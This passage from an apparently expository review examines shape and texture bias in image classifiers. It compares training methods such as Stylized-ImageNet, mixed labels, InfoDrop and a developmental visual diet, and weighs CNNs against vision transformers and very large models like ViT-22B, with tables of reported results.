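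Kayyam's position also allows for some contribution from the data. The abstract of *Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, which sets out this position, attributes the bias to architecture "rather than data or optimization alone".

Architecture affects shape bias. When Hermann and colleagues trained 16 networks with the same settings, those with higher ImageNet accuracy generally had a higher shape bias. A BagNet cannot represent global shape, however it is trained. But these networks are all convolutional, and replacing convolution with local attention barely changed shape bias (20.2%, versus 23.2% for the comparable CNN).

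Feedback, one of Kayyam's proposed remedies, has had mixed results so far. Hermann and colleagues measured shape bias in CORnet, a family of networks modelled on the primate visual system. CORnet-R, which has recurrent connections that let activity return to an earlier step, had a shape bias of 36.7%. CORnet-S, which best matched measurements of the brain, reached only 20.3%.

### What would decide between data and architecture

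Kayyam distinguishes between whether CNNs are inherently biased and which cue is more informative in natural images. To test for inherent bias, researchers need pictures in which shape and texture predict the label equally well. They could vary how easy each cue is to extract, from very distinct shapes with similar textures to similar shapes with very distinct textures. They should measure that ease without using the networks being tested. They would then train CNNs, perceptrons and transformers on the same pictures and record which cue each network follows when shape and texture indicate different labels.

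If the architecture is responsible, CNNs should follow texture even when shape is somewhat easier, and the other networks should not. If the data are responsible, all the networks should switch from texture to shape at about the same point. A result in between is quite possible, with CNNs switching later than the others. The distance between the switching points would then measure how much convolution contributes.

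The claim about global shape needs a different test, because a network can recognize a square from its corners. Researchers could use visual anagrams to train a CNN as well as to test it. They would train it on many pairs in which only the arrangement of the pieces predicts the class, then test it on pairs made of new pieces. If CNNs of every depth failed and other architectures succeeded with the same training, that would be strong evidence for Kayyam. If CNNs succeeded, that would show that they can learn to use arrangement and that training on ImageNet does too little to teach it.

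## Training networks to prefer shape

Geirhos and colleagues raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 22% to 81% by training it on Stylized-ImageNet (SIN). Other researchers have since changed the labels, blurred the photographs or suppressed some of the network's activations. These methods differ in how much they reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs, and in whether the network identifies more shapes correctly or only fewer textures.

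### How Stylized-ImageNet works

Geirhos and colleagues made SIN by using AdaIN to restyle every ImageNet training and validation photograph. For each photograph, a program picked a random painting from the 79,434 in the Painter by Numbers collection, cut the largest possible square from it, shrank the square to 224 × 224 pixels and transferred its style to the photograph. Each photograph received only one style, and each painting was used for about 16 photographs on average. The paintings were chosen at random, so two photographs from the same class usually have unrelated styles.

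The conflict images came from the slower method of Gatys and colleagues, to guard against networks that merely learn AdaIN's quirks. This is only a partial safeguard because both methods transfer style through the feature statistics of a VGG network. The filled silhouettes provide another check because they involve no style transfer. The SIN-trained network chose shape more often than the ordinary one on those images too. AlexNet and VGG-16 also shifted towards shape after training on SIN.

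Geirhos and colleagues then tested each kind of training on both kinds of image, using ResNet-50 and the patch-limited BagNets. The top-5 accuracies were:

| | ImageNet, tested on ImageNet | ImageNet, tested on SIN | SIN, tested on SIN | SIN, tested on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
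| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

The ResNet-50 trained on photographs recognised few SIN images, while the one trained on SIN did well on photographs without further training. Features that work without reliable texture thus seem to transfer better than features learned from photographs. However, the SIN network started from weights pretrained on ordinary ImageNet, because this gave better results than random weights. Some of its 82.6% accuracy on photographs may come from that earlier training.

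The repainting removed most of the fine texture that had let BagNets identify so many photographs. With patches 9 pixels wide, their accuracy fell from 70.0% on ImageNet to 10.0% on SIN. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that SIN forces a network to combine information over long distances. That is too strong if it means the network needs the whole outline, because BagNet-33 still reached 48.9% on SIN with patches that cover 2% of the image. Short contours probably survive the repainting and remain useful.

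### Adding the photographs back

A network trained only on SIN is much less accurate on ordinary images, so Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on SIN and ImageNet together. They then fine-tuned that network on ImageNet alone and called the result Shape-ResNet.

They also used all these networks for object detection, in which a program draws a rectangle around each object and names it. Each network supplied the features for Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, on the Pascal VOC 2007 photograph collection. The usual score, mAP50, combines how many objects the detector finds with how many of its answers are right. A rectangle counts as right if its overlap with the true rectangle is at least half of their combined area.

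| Training | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy | Detection (mAP50) | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 92.9% | 70.7% | 21.4% |
| SIN | 60.2% | 82.6% | 70.6% | 81.4% |
| SIN and ImageNet | 74.6% | 92.1% | 74.0% | 34.7% |
| Shape-ResNet | 76.7% | 93.3% | 75.1% | 20.5% |

Shape-ResNet was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network and 4.4 points better at detection. Geirhos and colleagues attribute the better detection to shape-based features, since the rectangles follow an object's overall form. The shape biases do not fit this explanation well. The SIN network had by far the strongest preference for shape but detected objects no better than the ordinary network, and Shape-ResNet, the best detector, had the weakest preference of the four. Shape-ResNet may have gained useful features without giving them more weight, or it may have benefited from more varied pictures.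 It had also trained for longer.

### Labels for both cues

SIN makes texture useless to the network. Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, instead reward the network for recognising both cues. They use AdaIN to combine two random training photographs, for example the shape of a chimpanzee with the texture of a lemon. If $y_s$ is the label of the photograph that supplies the shape and $y_t$ the label of the one that supplies the texture, the new picture gets the label

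$$\tilde y=\gamma y_s+(1-\gamma)y_t.$$

With $\gamma$ set to 0.8, the label for this picture is 80% chimpanzee and 20% lemon. The network also trains on the ordinary photographs. The two kinds of picture pass through separate normalisation layers, and at test time the network uses only the layers for ordinary photographs.

This training raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.4% to 76.9% for ResNet-50, from 78.0% to 78.9% for ResNet-101 and from 78.6% to 79.8% for ResNet-152. The gain disappeared when Li and colleagues labelled the same pictures by shape alone (76.2%, 78.0% and 78.6%), so the mixed labels mattered. Training on ordinary photographs for twice as long did not improve the two smaller networks and brought ResNet-152 only to 79.1%. Longer training alone is therefore less likely to explain Shape-ResNet's small gain.

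Shape and texture seem to help with different classes. A network trained on shape labels recognised obelisks well but fur coats poorly. One trained on texture labels recognised brain coral but often missed trolleybuses, whose sides carry changing advertisements.

Li and colleagues did not report a shape bias score. They measured accuracy on datasets that favour one cue, after training a new last layer for the photographs of materials:

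| ResNet-50 | Ordinary training | Shape labels | Texture labels | Mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 23.8% | 27.9% | 24.3% | 28.4% |
| Materials | 74.6% | 73.3% | 79.2% | 75.8% |

Mixed labels improved results on both, but only slightly on materials. This is evidence that the models became more sensitive to shape without becoming less sensitive to texture, but not that their preference changed. It supports Doshi and colleagues' view that integrating the two cues, rather than choosing between them, may lead to better vision models.

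### Silencing repetitive and weak responses

Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero, so that a network cannot depend too much on any of them. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning*, adapted it to suppress texture. Their method, InfoDrop, mostly drops responses to patches that resemble their surroundings. A patch of fur is predictable from the fur around it, while the tip of an ear is not. For a patch $p$ with neighbourhood $N$, they estimate the information $I$ and the weight $r$ for dropping the response as

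$$I(p)=-\log\sum_{p'\in N}e^{-\lVert p-p'\rVert^2/2h^2}+\text{const},\qquad r\propto e^{-I(p)/T}.$$

The setting $h$ determines how similar two patches have to be, and $T$ determines how selective the dropping is. Suppose the neighbourhood contains nine patches, including $p$ itself. If all nine are identical, as in the fur, the sum is 9. If $p$ is unlike the others, as at the tip of the ear, the sum is about 1. With $T=1$, the network is nine times as likely to select the fur for dropping as the tip of the ear, and with $T=2$ it is three times as likely.

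After this training, Shi and colleagues remove InfoDrop and train briefly on unaltered activations so that the final network works without the filter. They report that this network relies less on texture. However, the method favours local shape. It protects edges, corners, eyes and even the broad stripes of a tabby cat because they differ from what is next to them, but it does not reward the network for using the arrangement of these parts.

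Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, keep only the strongest responses in each feature map and set the rest to zero. Keeping 20% of a map with 784 positions leaves about 157 responses. The idea comes from the primary visual cortex of macaques, where only four to six in about a thousand neurons respond strongly to any one natural image. To find out what the strong responses encode, the researchers generated images from VGG-16's Gram matrices with and without those responses. Removing them eliminated most of the structure but left the texture.

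The operation substantially raised the shape bias of AlexNet and VGG-16 even when the researchers added it after training. The filters had not changed, so the networks must have given more weight to shape information they already had, or less to texture.

The researchers also trained ResNet-18 with the operation on two sets of ten ImageNet classes, and tested it on ordinary photographs and on versions repainted with AdaIN:

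| | Ordinary, set 1 | Repainted, set 1 | Ordinary, set 2 | Repainted, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 87.8% | 49.3% | 81.3% | 52.4% |
| Strongest 20% kept | 89.4% | 55.4% | 83.4% | 59.7% |
| Strongest 20%, each replaced by their average | 84.9% | 56.8% | 75.5% | 53.1% |

Keeping only the strongest responses improved accuracy on both kinds of picture. In the last row, the network receives only the positions of the strong responses and one number per map, yet it did at least as well on repainted pictures as the standard network, so much of the useful information must be in the positions. The researchers tested only small sets of classes that they had picked for their distinctive shapes. Doshi and colleagues found that silencing weaker units barely improved recognition of visual anagrams, so the operation probably strengthens the use of local shape more than that of global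 shape.

Sawada and colleagues made an even smaller change, to the pooling layers. Normally a pooling window compares neighbouring positions. They made it skip every other position, so that a 3 × 3 window covers an area of 5 × 5 while still comparing nine values. They left all the convolutional weights of a ResNeXt-50 as they were and trained a new last layer for each dataset:

| | Ordinary pooling | Wider pooling |
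|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5% | 53.6% |
| Silhouettes | 92.9% | 93.4% |
| Anime faces | 70.8% | 69.2% |
| Traffic signs | 84.7% | 86.4% |
| Textures | 46.6% | 42.9% |
| Dog breeds | 71.5% | 58.7% |

Sawada and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards shape, but they did not run a conflict test. They recommend wider pooling for datasets in which shape dominates. They identify these datasets by smoothing away fine detail and measuring how similar the images remain. All of the first four datasets pass their threshold of 0.8, yet accuracy fell on two, including the sketches, which had the highest similarity of all (0.999). The losses on textures and dog breeds suggest that wider pooling makes fine detail harder to use, but there is little evidence that it helps networks use shape.

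### The developmental visual diet

Lu and colleagues train networks on images that imitate the development of eyesight from birth to age 25, a method they call the developmental visual diet (DVD). They collected published measurements of sharpness of vision, contrast sensitivity and colour sensitivity at different ages and fitted a curve to each. The curves determine how strongly to degrade the training images at each simulated age. The test images are not degraded.

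For sharpness, they apply a Gaussian blur with standard deviation

$$\sigma=\frac{4\cdot(20/600)\cdot w}{100\,x},$$

where $w$ is the width of the image in pixels and $x$ is visual acuity, written as on an eye chart. A person with 20/600 vision has to stand 20 feet away to see what a normal adult sees from 600. For an image 224 pixels wide, $\sigma$ is about 9 pixels at 20/600 and 0.3 pixels at the adult norm of 20/20.

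For contrast, they split the image into waves of different frequencies and delete every wave whose power is below

$$\theta_t=\frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}.$$

Here $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest wave, $t$ is the simulated age in months, and $C_t$ is the contrast sensitivity at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. The settings $\beta$ and $\lambda$ control how high the threshold starts and how fast it falls. With $\beta=0.0001$ and a sensitivity near zero, a wave is kept only if its power is at least a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's. For colour, the method blends the photograph with a grey copy, using less of the copy as the simulated age increases.

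Lu and colleagues compared many settings on mini-ecoset, a collection of 280,000 images, and picked three that balance shape bias and accuracy differently. They then used the same settings on ecoset, which has 1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories. For ResNet-50, the shape biases were:

| | Simulated months per pass | Mini-ecoset | Ecoset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 32% | 34% |
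| DVD-P (favours accuracy) | 4 | 73% | 70% |
| DVD-B (balanced) | 2 | 82% | 83% |
| DVD-S (favours shape) | 1 | 94% | 90% |

When the simulated development is slower, the network trains longer on degraded images and prefers shape more. DVD-S comes close to the 96% shape bias of human adults. On ecoset, DVD-P also raised accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%, while DVD-B lowered it by 4.3 points. The order of the three versions was the same on ImageNet, and DVD-B raised shape bias in all eight other architectures that Lu and colleagues tried. They chose the settings partly by shape bias on mini-ecoset, so the results on ecoset and ImageNet are better evidence. The shape-bias scores are medians over 16 categories, so they are not exactly comparable with the 81% for SIN.

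Earlier work on this kind of training had concentrated on blur, which had only a small effect on its own in this experiment. The experiment may understate blur's importance, because all the networks, including the ordinary one, were already trained with random blur.

DVD-B had a strong shape bias by a simulated age of about 20 months, which Lu and colleagues compare with children, who prefer shape by about age two. The match means little, because the simulated age depends on how many months each pass through the data is set to represent. At two months per pass, 20 months is ten passes, and a different setting would give the tenth pass a different age.

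Lu and colleagues also tested the networks on IllusionBench, whose 6,874 pictures hide a shape such as a teapot or a guitar in the layout of a scene such as a forest. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7% of the pictures, compared with 14.3% for one trained on stylised images, 16.4% for DVD-P and 36.2% for DVD-S. The hidden shapes have no texture of their own and exist only as large arrangements, so these results are better evidence of sensitivity to global shape than those of the conflict test. However, DVD-S may have an advantage specific to this test, since blurring a picture removes the scene's details and probably makes the hidden shape easier to see.

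### More shape answers or fewer texture answers

Mummadi and colleagues give the clearest comparison of how different methods affect each cue, because they counted shape answers and texture answers separately. They used an edge detector to turn photographs into black-and-white edge maps, which keep contours but not texture. They trained a ResNet-18 first on the edge maps and then on edge maps and photographs together.

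They also varied the style of photographs inside the network. Before each of its four stages, they replaced the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of every feature map $x$ with random values:

$$\hat x=\hat s\,\frac{x-\mu}{s}+\hat\mu,\qquad \hat s\sim U(0.1,\,1),\quad \hat\mu\sim U(-1,\,1).$$

This is the AdaIN formula with random numbers in place of a painting's statistics. The table shows how the networks classified 100 conflict images whose shape and texture both belonged to the network's 20 classes. Every network except the first trained with random statistics.

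| Training images | Shape | Texture | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, no random statistics | 11 | 39 | 50 | 22% |
| Photographs | 18 | 20 | 62 | 47% |
| Stylised images and photographs | 32 | 2 | 66 | 94% |
| Edge maps and photographs | 46 | 15 | 39 | 75% |
| Stylised edge maps and photographs | 55 | 6 | 39 | 90% |
| Edge maps, then stylised images and photographs | 58 | 6 | 36 | 91% |

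Stylised images gave the highest shape bias, but the network trained on edge maps named 14 more shapes correctly. The stylised network scored higher because it gave almost no texture answers. Random statistics alone more than doubled shape bias, mostly by reducing texture answers. They improved shape recognition more when combined with edge maps, raising the number of correct shapes from 155 to 193 on the larger set of 400 images whose shape belonged to one of the 20 classes.

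The networks ranked in the same order by number of shape answers on the set of 400 images as on the set of 100, which is a small sample. With 200 classes, training on edge maps and then stylised images again produced more shape answers (337 out of 880) than training on stylised images without edge maps (273), and ordinary training produced 90.

Edge maps are the best documented way to raise shape match, and stylised images raise it too while nearly eliminating texture match. The simple augmentations that Hermann and colleagues combined tripled shape match and halved texture match. Networks trained on the developmental diet gave shape answers more often as training went on. Rotation prediction is the clearest case of a method that lowers texture match without raising shape match, at least for ResNet-50.

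### The cost in accuracy

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. Networks with a higher shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary test photographs, with no major exceptions. This correlation does not establish that preferring shape reduces accuracy, because two of the most texture-biased networks, with shape biases of 13% and 17%, came from modern training recipes designed for high accuracy, and something else in those recipes could explain both the texture bias and the accuracy.

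The loss of accuracy also depends on how much a network trains on ordinary photographs. Training on SIN alone lowered ImageNet accuracy by 16 points. Adding the photographs reduced the loss to 1.5 points but also removed most of the preference for shape. Mummadi and colleagues did better on their 20 classes, where all the networks had an accuracy of about 87%. They achieved this by weighting errors on edge maps a hundredth as much as errors on photographs. A larger weight preserved more of the shape bias but lowered accuracy.

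The classes probably matter too. Fine detail helps a network tell apart ImageNet's many dog breeds, whereas ecoset's categories are closer to everyday words. This may be why DVD-P could double the shape bias on ecoset and still gain two points of accuracy.

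## Shape bias in vision transformers

Vision transformers usually score higher than older CNNs on the conflict test, and several researchers have credited self-attention for this. The first comparisons could not establish that self-attention was the cause, because the transformers often also differed from the CNNs in size, training data or augmentation. In later comparisons, where the models differ in fewer ways, self-attention makes less difference.

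### Why self-attention might favour shape, and why it might not

A ViT can relate a cat's ear to its tail in the first layer, whereas a CNN needs several layers to do so. Relating distant parts this early might make global shape easier to learn.

But a ViT doesn't have to use this ability. In the first layer, each patch's vector describes only its own 16 × 16 pixels, which is often enough to show fur but rarely a whole ear. If patches of fur then mostly attend to other patches of fur, self-attention produces a summary of the fur over the whole cat, and that summary is a texture statistic.

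Self-attention also has no information about the order of the patches except what the position embeddings supply. Each output is a sum, $\sum_j a_jv_j$, and reordering the patches only reorders the terms. Without position embeddings, a ViT would therefore make the same prediction for a photograph and for a copy with its 196 patches shuffled.

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, found that a transformer without position embeddings still classified photographs reasonably well. They also tested DeiT, a family of ViTs that uses heavy augmentation to train on ImageNet alone, on photographs whose pieces had been shuffled. DeiT has position embeddings, yet it kept more of its accuracy than CNNs did. They conclude that these embeddings contribute little information about an image's structure.

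Part of DeiT's advantage on shuffled images may come from how it divides them into patches. A CNN's filters run across the artificial edges that shuffling creates. If the cuts fall on the borders between DeiT's patches, every patch stays intact, and DeiT's accuracy did peak when the shuffled pieces matched its patches. Its tolerance of shuffling also depends on training. After training on Stylized-ImageNet, DeiT lost about as much accuracy from shuffling as a ResNet-50 with the same kind of training.

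### Early comparisons with ResNet-50

Naseer and colleagues compared DeiT-S, which has 22 million weights, with a ResNet-50 of similar size. DeiT-S had the higher shape bias after training on ordinary ImageNet. However, DeiT's training included much heavier augmentation, and augmentation alone can raise a ResNet-50's shape bias by tens of points.

*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta et al., 2021) controlled the training data better. It tested four ViTs and a ResNet-50, all pretrained on the full ImageNet of about 14 million photographs and then trained on the usual 1,000 classes. The ViTs again had the higher shape bias, but they were also several times larger than the ResNet-50.

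Tuli and colleagues also asked whether the networks make the same mistakes as people. They used Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two observers are both right or both wrong on the same images, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies and $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement. If a person and a network are each right 80% of the time, chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. An observed agreement of 0.84 then gives a kappa of 0.16/0.32 = 0.5.

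On the conflict images, the ViTs agreed with people more than the ResNet-50 did, as measured by kappa. The spread of their errors over the 16 shape categories was also closer to people's. But kappa doesn't depend on which wrong answer was given. When Tuli and colleagues compared all 240 possible confusions, such as mistaking a cat for a truck, the ResNet-50 was closer to people than the ViTs were. This comparison is noisier, because 1,200 images provide at most five errors per confusion on average, but it includes the many wrong answers that the shape bias score leaves out.

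Tuli and colleagues then trained one ViT and the ResNet-50 further on photographs with blur, noise, colour distortion and other alterations. Shape bias rose in both, but the ResNet-50's errors became less like people's, while the similarity of the ViT's errors to people's did not change significantly. A network can therefore classify images by shape more often without making more human-like mistakes.

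### A separate token for shape

DeiT adds a class token, an extra vector, to the sequence of patches. This token gathers information from the patches through self-attention, and the classification layer uses it to classify the object. Naseer and colleagues added a shape token that works in the same way but learns by distillation. It is trained to reproduce the outputs of another network, the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on stylised images.

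The table compares the two tokens with DeiT models trained directly on stylised images:

| Model | Token used | ImageNet accuracy | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T, trained on stylised images | Class | 40.5% | 87% |
| DeiT-T, with distillation | Class | 71.8% | 35% |
| DeiT-T, with distillation | Shape | 63.4% | 44% |
| DeiT-S, trained on stylised images | Class | 52.5% | 93% |
| DeiT-S, with distillation | Class | 75.3% | 39% |
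| DeiT-S, with distillation | Shape | 67.7% | 47% |

Training on stylised images brought DeiT-S close to the human shape-bias score of 96% but greatly reduced its accuracy. With distillation, one network gives two answers, and the answer from its shape token follows shape 8 or 9 percentage points more often than the other. Naseer and colleagues describe this as high shape bias and high texture bias in the same model, but the shape token's answers still followed texture more often than shape.

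Their claim that a CNN could not easily do the same is doubtful, because retraining only the last layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 on stylised images also raises its shape bias. A CNN that kept its old last layer alongside the new one would give two answers with different biases.

Distillation also helped DeiT locate objects. Naseer and colleagues turned the tokens' attention into a map of the object and scored its overlap with the true region, as Islam and colleagues did for their read-outs. For DeiT-S, the overlap was 29.2% after ordinary training, while distillation raised it to 42.4% for the shape token and 42.0% for the class token. A higher shape bias did not always improve the maps, however. Stylised training gave the smaller DeiT-T a shape bias of 87%, but its overlap fell slightly, from 32.2% to 29.4%.

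### Attention without long range, and long range without attention

Hermann and colleagues found that replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with self-attention over a 7 × 7 neighbourhood lowered its shape bias only slightly, from 23.2% to 20.2%. They trained both networks with the same settings. The attention network's shape match was slightly lower (12.8% against 14.4%) and its texture match slightly higher (50.7% against 47.7%).

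This is good evidence that weighting positions by their content does not by itself produce a preference for shape. It does not rule out that attention across the whole image does, because local attention covers only nearby positions.

CNNs with very large filters have long range but no attention, so they can test whether range alone increases shape bias. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) compares RepLKNet, a CNN of this kind, with the Swin transformer, which has a similar overall design but only local attention. RepLKNet had the higher shape bias, while a version with 3 × 3 filters scored about the same as ResNet-152, an ordinary CNN. The paper concludes that shape bias depends on the effective receptive field and not on the query-key-value mechanism.

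In *Scaling Up Your Kernels* (2024), UniRepLKNet, a successor to RepLKNet, made 20% more of its decisions by shape than RepLKNet did and had a higher shape bias than existing CNNs and ViTs. Both large-filter networks were pretrained on the full ImageNet collection, so comparing them with networks trained on less data does not isolate the effect of the filters.

### ConvNeXt and ViT at similar accuracy

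Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, argue that ResNet is an unfair opponent for ViT, because ViTs usually have better training recipes and newer components. They used ConvNeXt instead, a modern CNN that matches transformers in accuracy. The supervised networks had all pretrained on the full ImageNet collection. The others had learned to match images with captions, as CLIP does. These were the shape biases:

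| Size | ConvNeXt, supervised | ViT, supervised | ConvNeXt, captions | ViT, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 28.1% | – | – | – |
| Small | 31.6% | 35.0% | – | – |
| Base | 33.3% | 39.8% | 45.9% | 46.4% |
| Large | 39.8% | 51.3% | 56.9% | 53.9% |
| Huge | 41.3% | 57.1% | 67.0% | 58.5% |

The two supervised Base networks are the closest match. They have 89 and 87 million weights and the same ImageNet accuracy (85.5%), and the ViT's shape bias is 6.5 points higher. The gap seems to grow with size, but networks with the same size label can differ widely in size. The Huge ViT has 632 million weights, while the Huge ConvNeXt has only 350 million. The Large ViT is a better match for the Huge ConvNeXt, since it has 304 million weights, needs about as much computation and has the same accuracy (87.0%). Its shape bias is 10 points higher than the Huge ConvNeXt's.

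When the networks are trained on captions, the ViTs' lead almost disappears at Base size and reverses in the larger networks. The Huge ConvNeXt scored 8.5 points higher than a ViT with nearly twice as many weights. If the lead were a built-in effect of self-attention, it should not reverse when the training task changes. The larger networks were also trained on about two billion images instead of 400 million, so the rise from Base to Large in these columns does not isolate the effect of size.

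Even the supervised comparison is not fully controlled. Vishniakov and colleagues used published networks, so the ViTs and ConvNeXts had different training recipes, which may explain some of the 6.5 to 10 point difference.

### What the training objective changes

In *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of pretraining the same architecture, ViT-B/16, on ImageNet photographs without labels. One was contrastive learning (MoCo v3), which, like SimCLR, trains the network to give altered views of one photograph similar features. The other was masked-image modelling (SimMIM), which hides some patches of a photograph and trains the network to reconstruct them.

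To measure how far attention reaches, Park and colleagues averaged the distance between patches, weighted by attention. If $r_i$ is the position of patch $i$ and there are $N$ patches, this attention distance is

$$D=\frac1N\sum_i\sum_j a_{ij}\,\lVert r_i-r_j\rVert.$$

In the later layers, the contrastive network's attention reached much farther. The masked network attended mainly to nearby and similar patches, although its architecture allowed it to attend anywhere in the image.

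Park and colleagues then trained a linear probe on each network and tested it on stylised images. The contrastive network depended more on shape than a supervised ViT did, while the masked network depended more on texture. Fine noise also reduced the masked network's accuracy more. When they trained both networks further with ImageNet labels, the difference remained but became much smaller.

The objective may not explain the whole difference. SimCLR's higher shape bias in a ResNet-50 seems to come largely from the way it alters training images, and the same may be true of MoCo v3. Park and colleagues also equate coarse patterns in the activations with shape and fine ones with texture. This is only roughly right, because a sharp outline is also fine detail.

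Long-range attention is also weak evidence that a network represents global shape. In the contrastive network's later layers, almost every patch had the same attention map, which traced the object's outline. Such a map can separate the object from its background without representing how the object's parts, such as an animal's ears and body, are arranged.

ViTs seem to acquire this simpler ability under many kinds of training. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes probes that test whether a network's activations distinguish an object from its background. In several models, randomising the textures did not impair the probes, and the ability appeared after supervised, self-supervised and vision-language training. Shape cues are therefore sufficient for this task in those models, but the finding does not show that self-attention is necessary.

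### Swin and CMT

Kim and colleagues compared networks with different architectures but similar training, and measured sensitivity to shape separately from preference for it. Swin and CMT were more sensitive to shape than the plain ViT. Swin's attention windows shift from layer to layer, so information spreads gradually across the image. CMT combines convolutions, which extract local features, with attention over the whole image. Kim and colleagues suggest that a plain ViT is poor at encoding local features and that building up from local to global structure helps a network recognise shape.

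The conflict test, which measures preference, missed this advantage. CMT's shape preference hardly differed from the plain ViT's, and Swin's was lower.

Swin's results also complicate the explanation based on long-range processing. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* proposes that Swin's local windows may explain its low shape bias, but they did not make it worse at recognising shapes in Kim and colleagues' images. However, those images contain internal contours as well as outlines, so a network could score well on them by recognising local shape.

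### How much is architecture and how much is training

Among supervised networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 has a shape bias of about 22%, the Base ConvNeXt 33% and the Base ViT 40%. ConvNeXt is also a CNN, so about 11 of the 18 points between the ResNet-50 and the ViT must come from more data, larger size, better training or improvements to the convolutional design. By this rough calculation, the change from convolution to self-attention accounts for at most 6.5 points, or about 10 in the larger ConvNeXt and ViT pair, and differences in training recipe may explain some of that.

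Training can have a much larger effect than architecture. Simple image alterations and longer training raised a ResNet-50's shape bias by 43 points, and training on captions instead of labels coincided with an increase of nearly 13 points for the Base ConvNeXt. Architecture also had a modest effect in tests other than the conflict test. In the cue-suppression experiments, a ViT and ConvNeXtV2 relied on local shape to about the same degree. On the visual anagrams, the supervised ViT did only slightly better than ResNet-50, while DINOv2, a ViT of similar size with different training, did far better than both.

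The evidence best supports the view that self-attention gives supervised networks at most a small advantage in shape bias, and that its spatial range probably matters more than its mechanism. A cleaner test would train a ViT, a large-filter CNN and a small-filter CNN on the same images with the same recipe, and report shape match and texture match separately.

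## Very large models, vision-language models and generative classifiers

The ImageNet networks behind the original texture-bias result were trained on about 1.3 million photographs. By 2021 researchers were training classifiers on hundreds of millions of images, and by 2023 on billions. Shape bias rose over the same period and reached the human level in a few models. But the larger models usually differed from the older ones in several ways, so it is hard to say what raised their scores.

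### Matching people's accuracy and matching their errors

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. Twenty-four of the models were standard CNNs trained on ImageNet. The others included self-supervised and adversarially trained networks, vision transformers, CLIP, and CNNs trained on up to 940 million images. Five of the image sets were sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, stylised photographs and images with conflicting shape and texture. The other twelve had distortions such as noise, blur, low contrast and rotation. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories, for a total of 85,120 trials.

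The best models matched or exceeded people's accuracy on most of these sets. More training data made the biggest difference, even for standard convolutional designs. A vision transformer trained on 14 million images was more accurate than people on average, and Noisy Student, a CNN trained on 300 million images, exceeded their accuracy by a wide margin.

Accuracy doesn't show whether a model fails on the same images as people do. If a person and a model are each right on 95% of images but never wrong on the same one, both are right on 90% of them, which looks like strong agreement. Cohen's kappa, which Tuli and colleagues also used to compare errors, corrects for agreement expected by chance and is slightly below zero in this case (−0.05).

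The models had made less progress by this measure. On 12 of the 17 sets, the more accurate models did not make more human-like errors. The exceptions were sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, conflict images and blurred photographs. People were still ahead on these five, and a model's accuracy almost perfectly predicted how closely its errors resembled people's errors. All five sets remove fine texture or make it misleading, so a model probably has to use contours to do well on them. Models trained on large web collections may also have seen many drawings, which would make some of these sets less of a distribution shift for them than for a network trained on ImageNet.

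None of the 52 models reached the human shape bias of 96%.

### ViT-22B

Two years later, a much larger vision transformer came closer. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) trained ViT-22B, which has roughly 250 times as many weights as the Base-sized ViT, on about four billion labelled images. They fine-tuned three versions on ImageNet, with images 224, 384 and 560 pixels wide. The 384-pixel version had a shape bias of 87%, the highest recorded for a vision model at the time.

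The three versions started from the same pretrained weights, but they behaved quite differently on the 17 sets of altered images. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, list these results:

| | Accuracy on the 17 sets | Error consistency with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56% | 0.21 |
| Noisy Student | 83% | 0.17 |
| ViT-22B, 224 pixels | 84% | 0.20 |
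| ViT-22B, 384 pixels | 80% | 0.26 |
| ViT-22B, 560 pixels | 64% | 0.28 |

Of the versions of ViT-22B, the most accurate made the least human-like errors and the least accurate made the most human-like ones. A single figure for "ViT-22B" therefore depends on how that version's training was finished as well as on the model's size.

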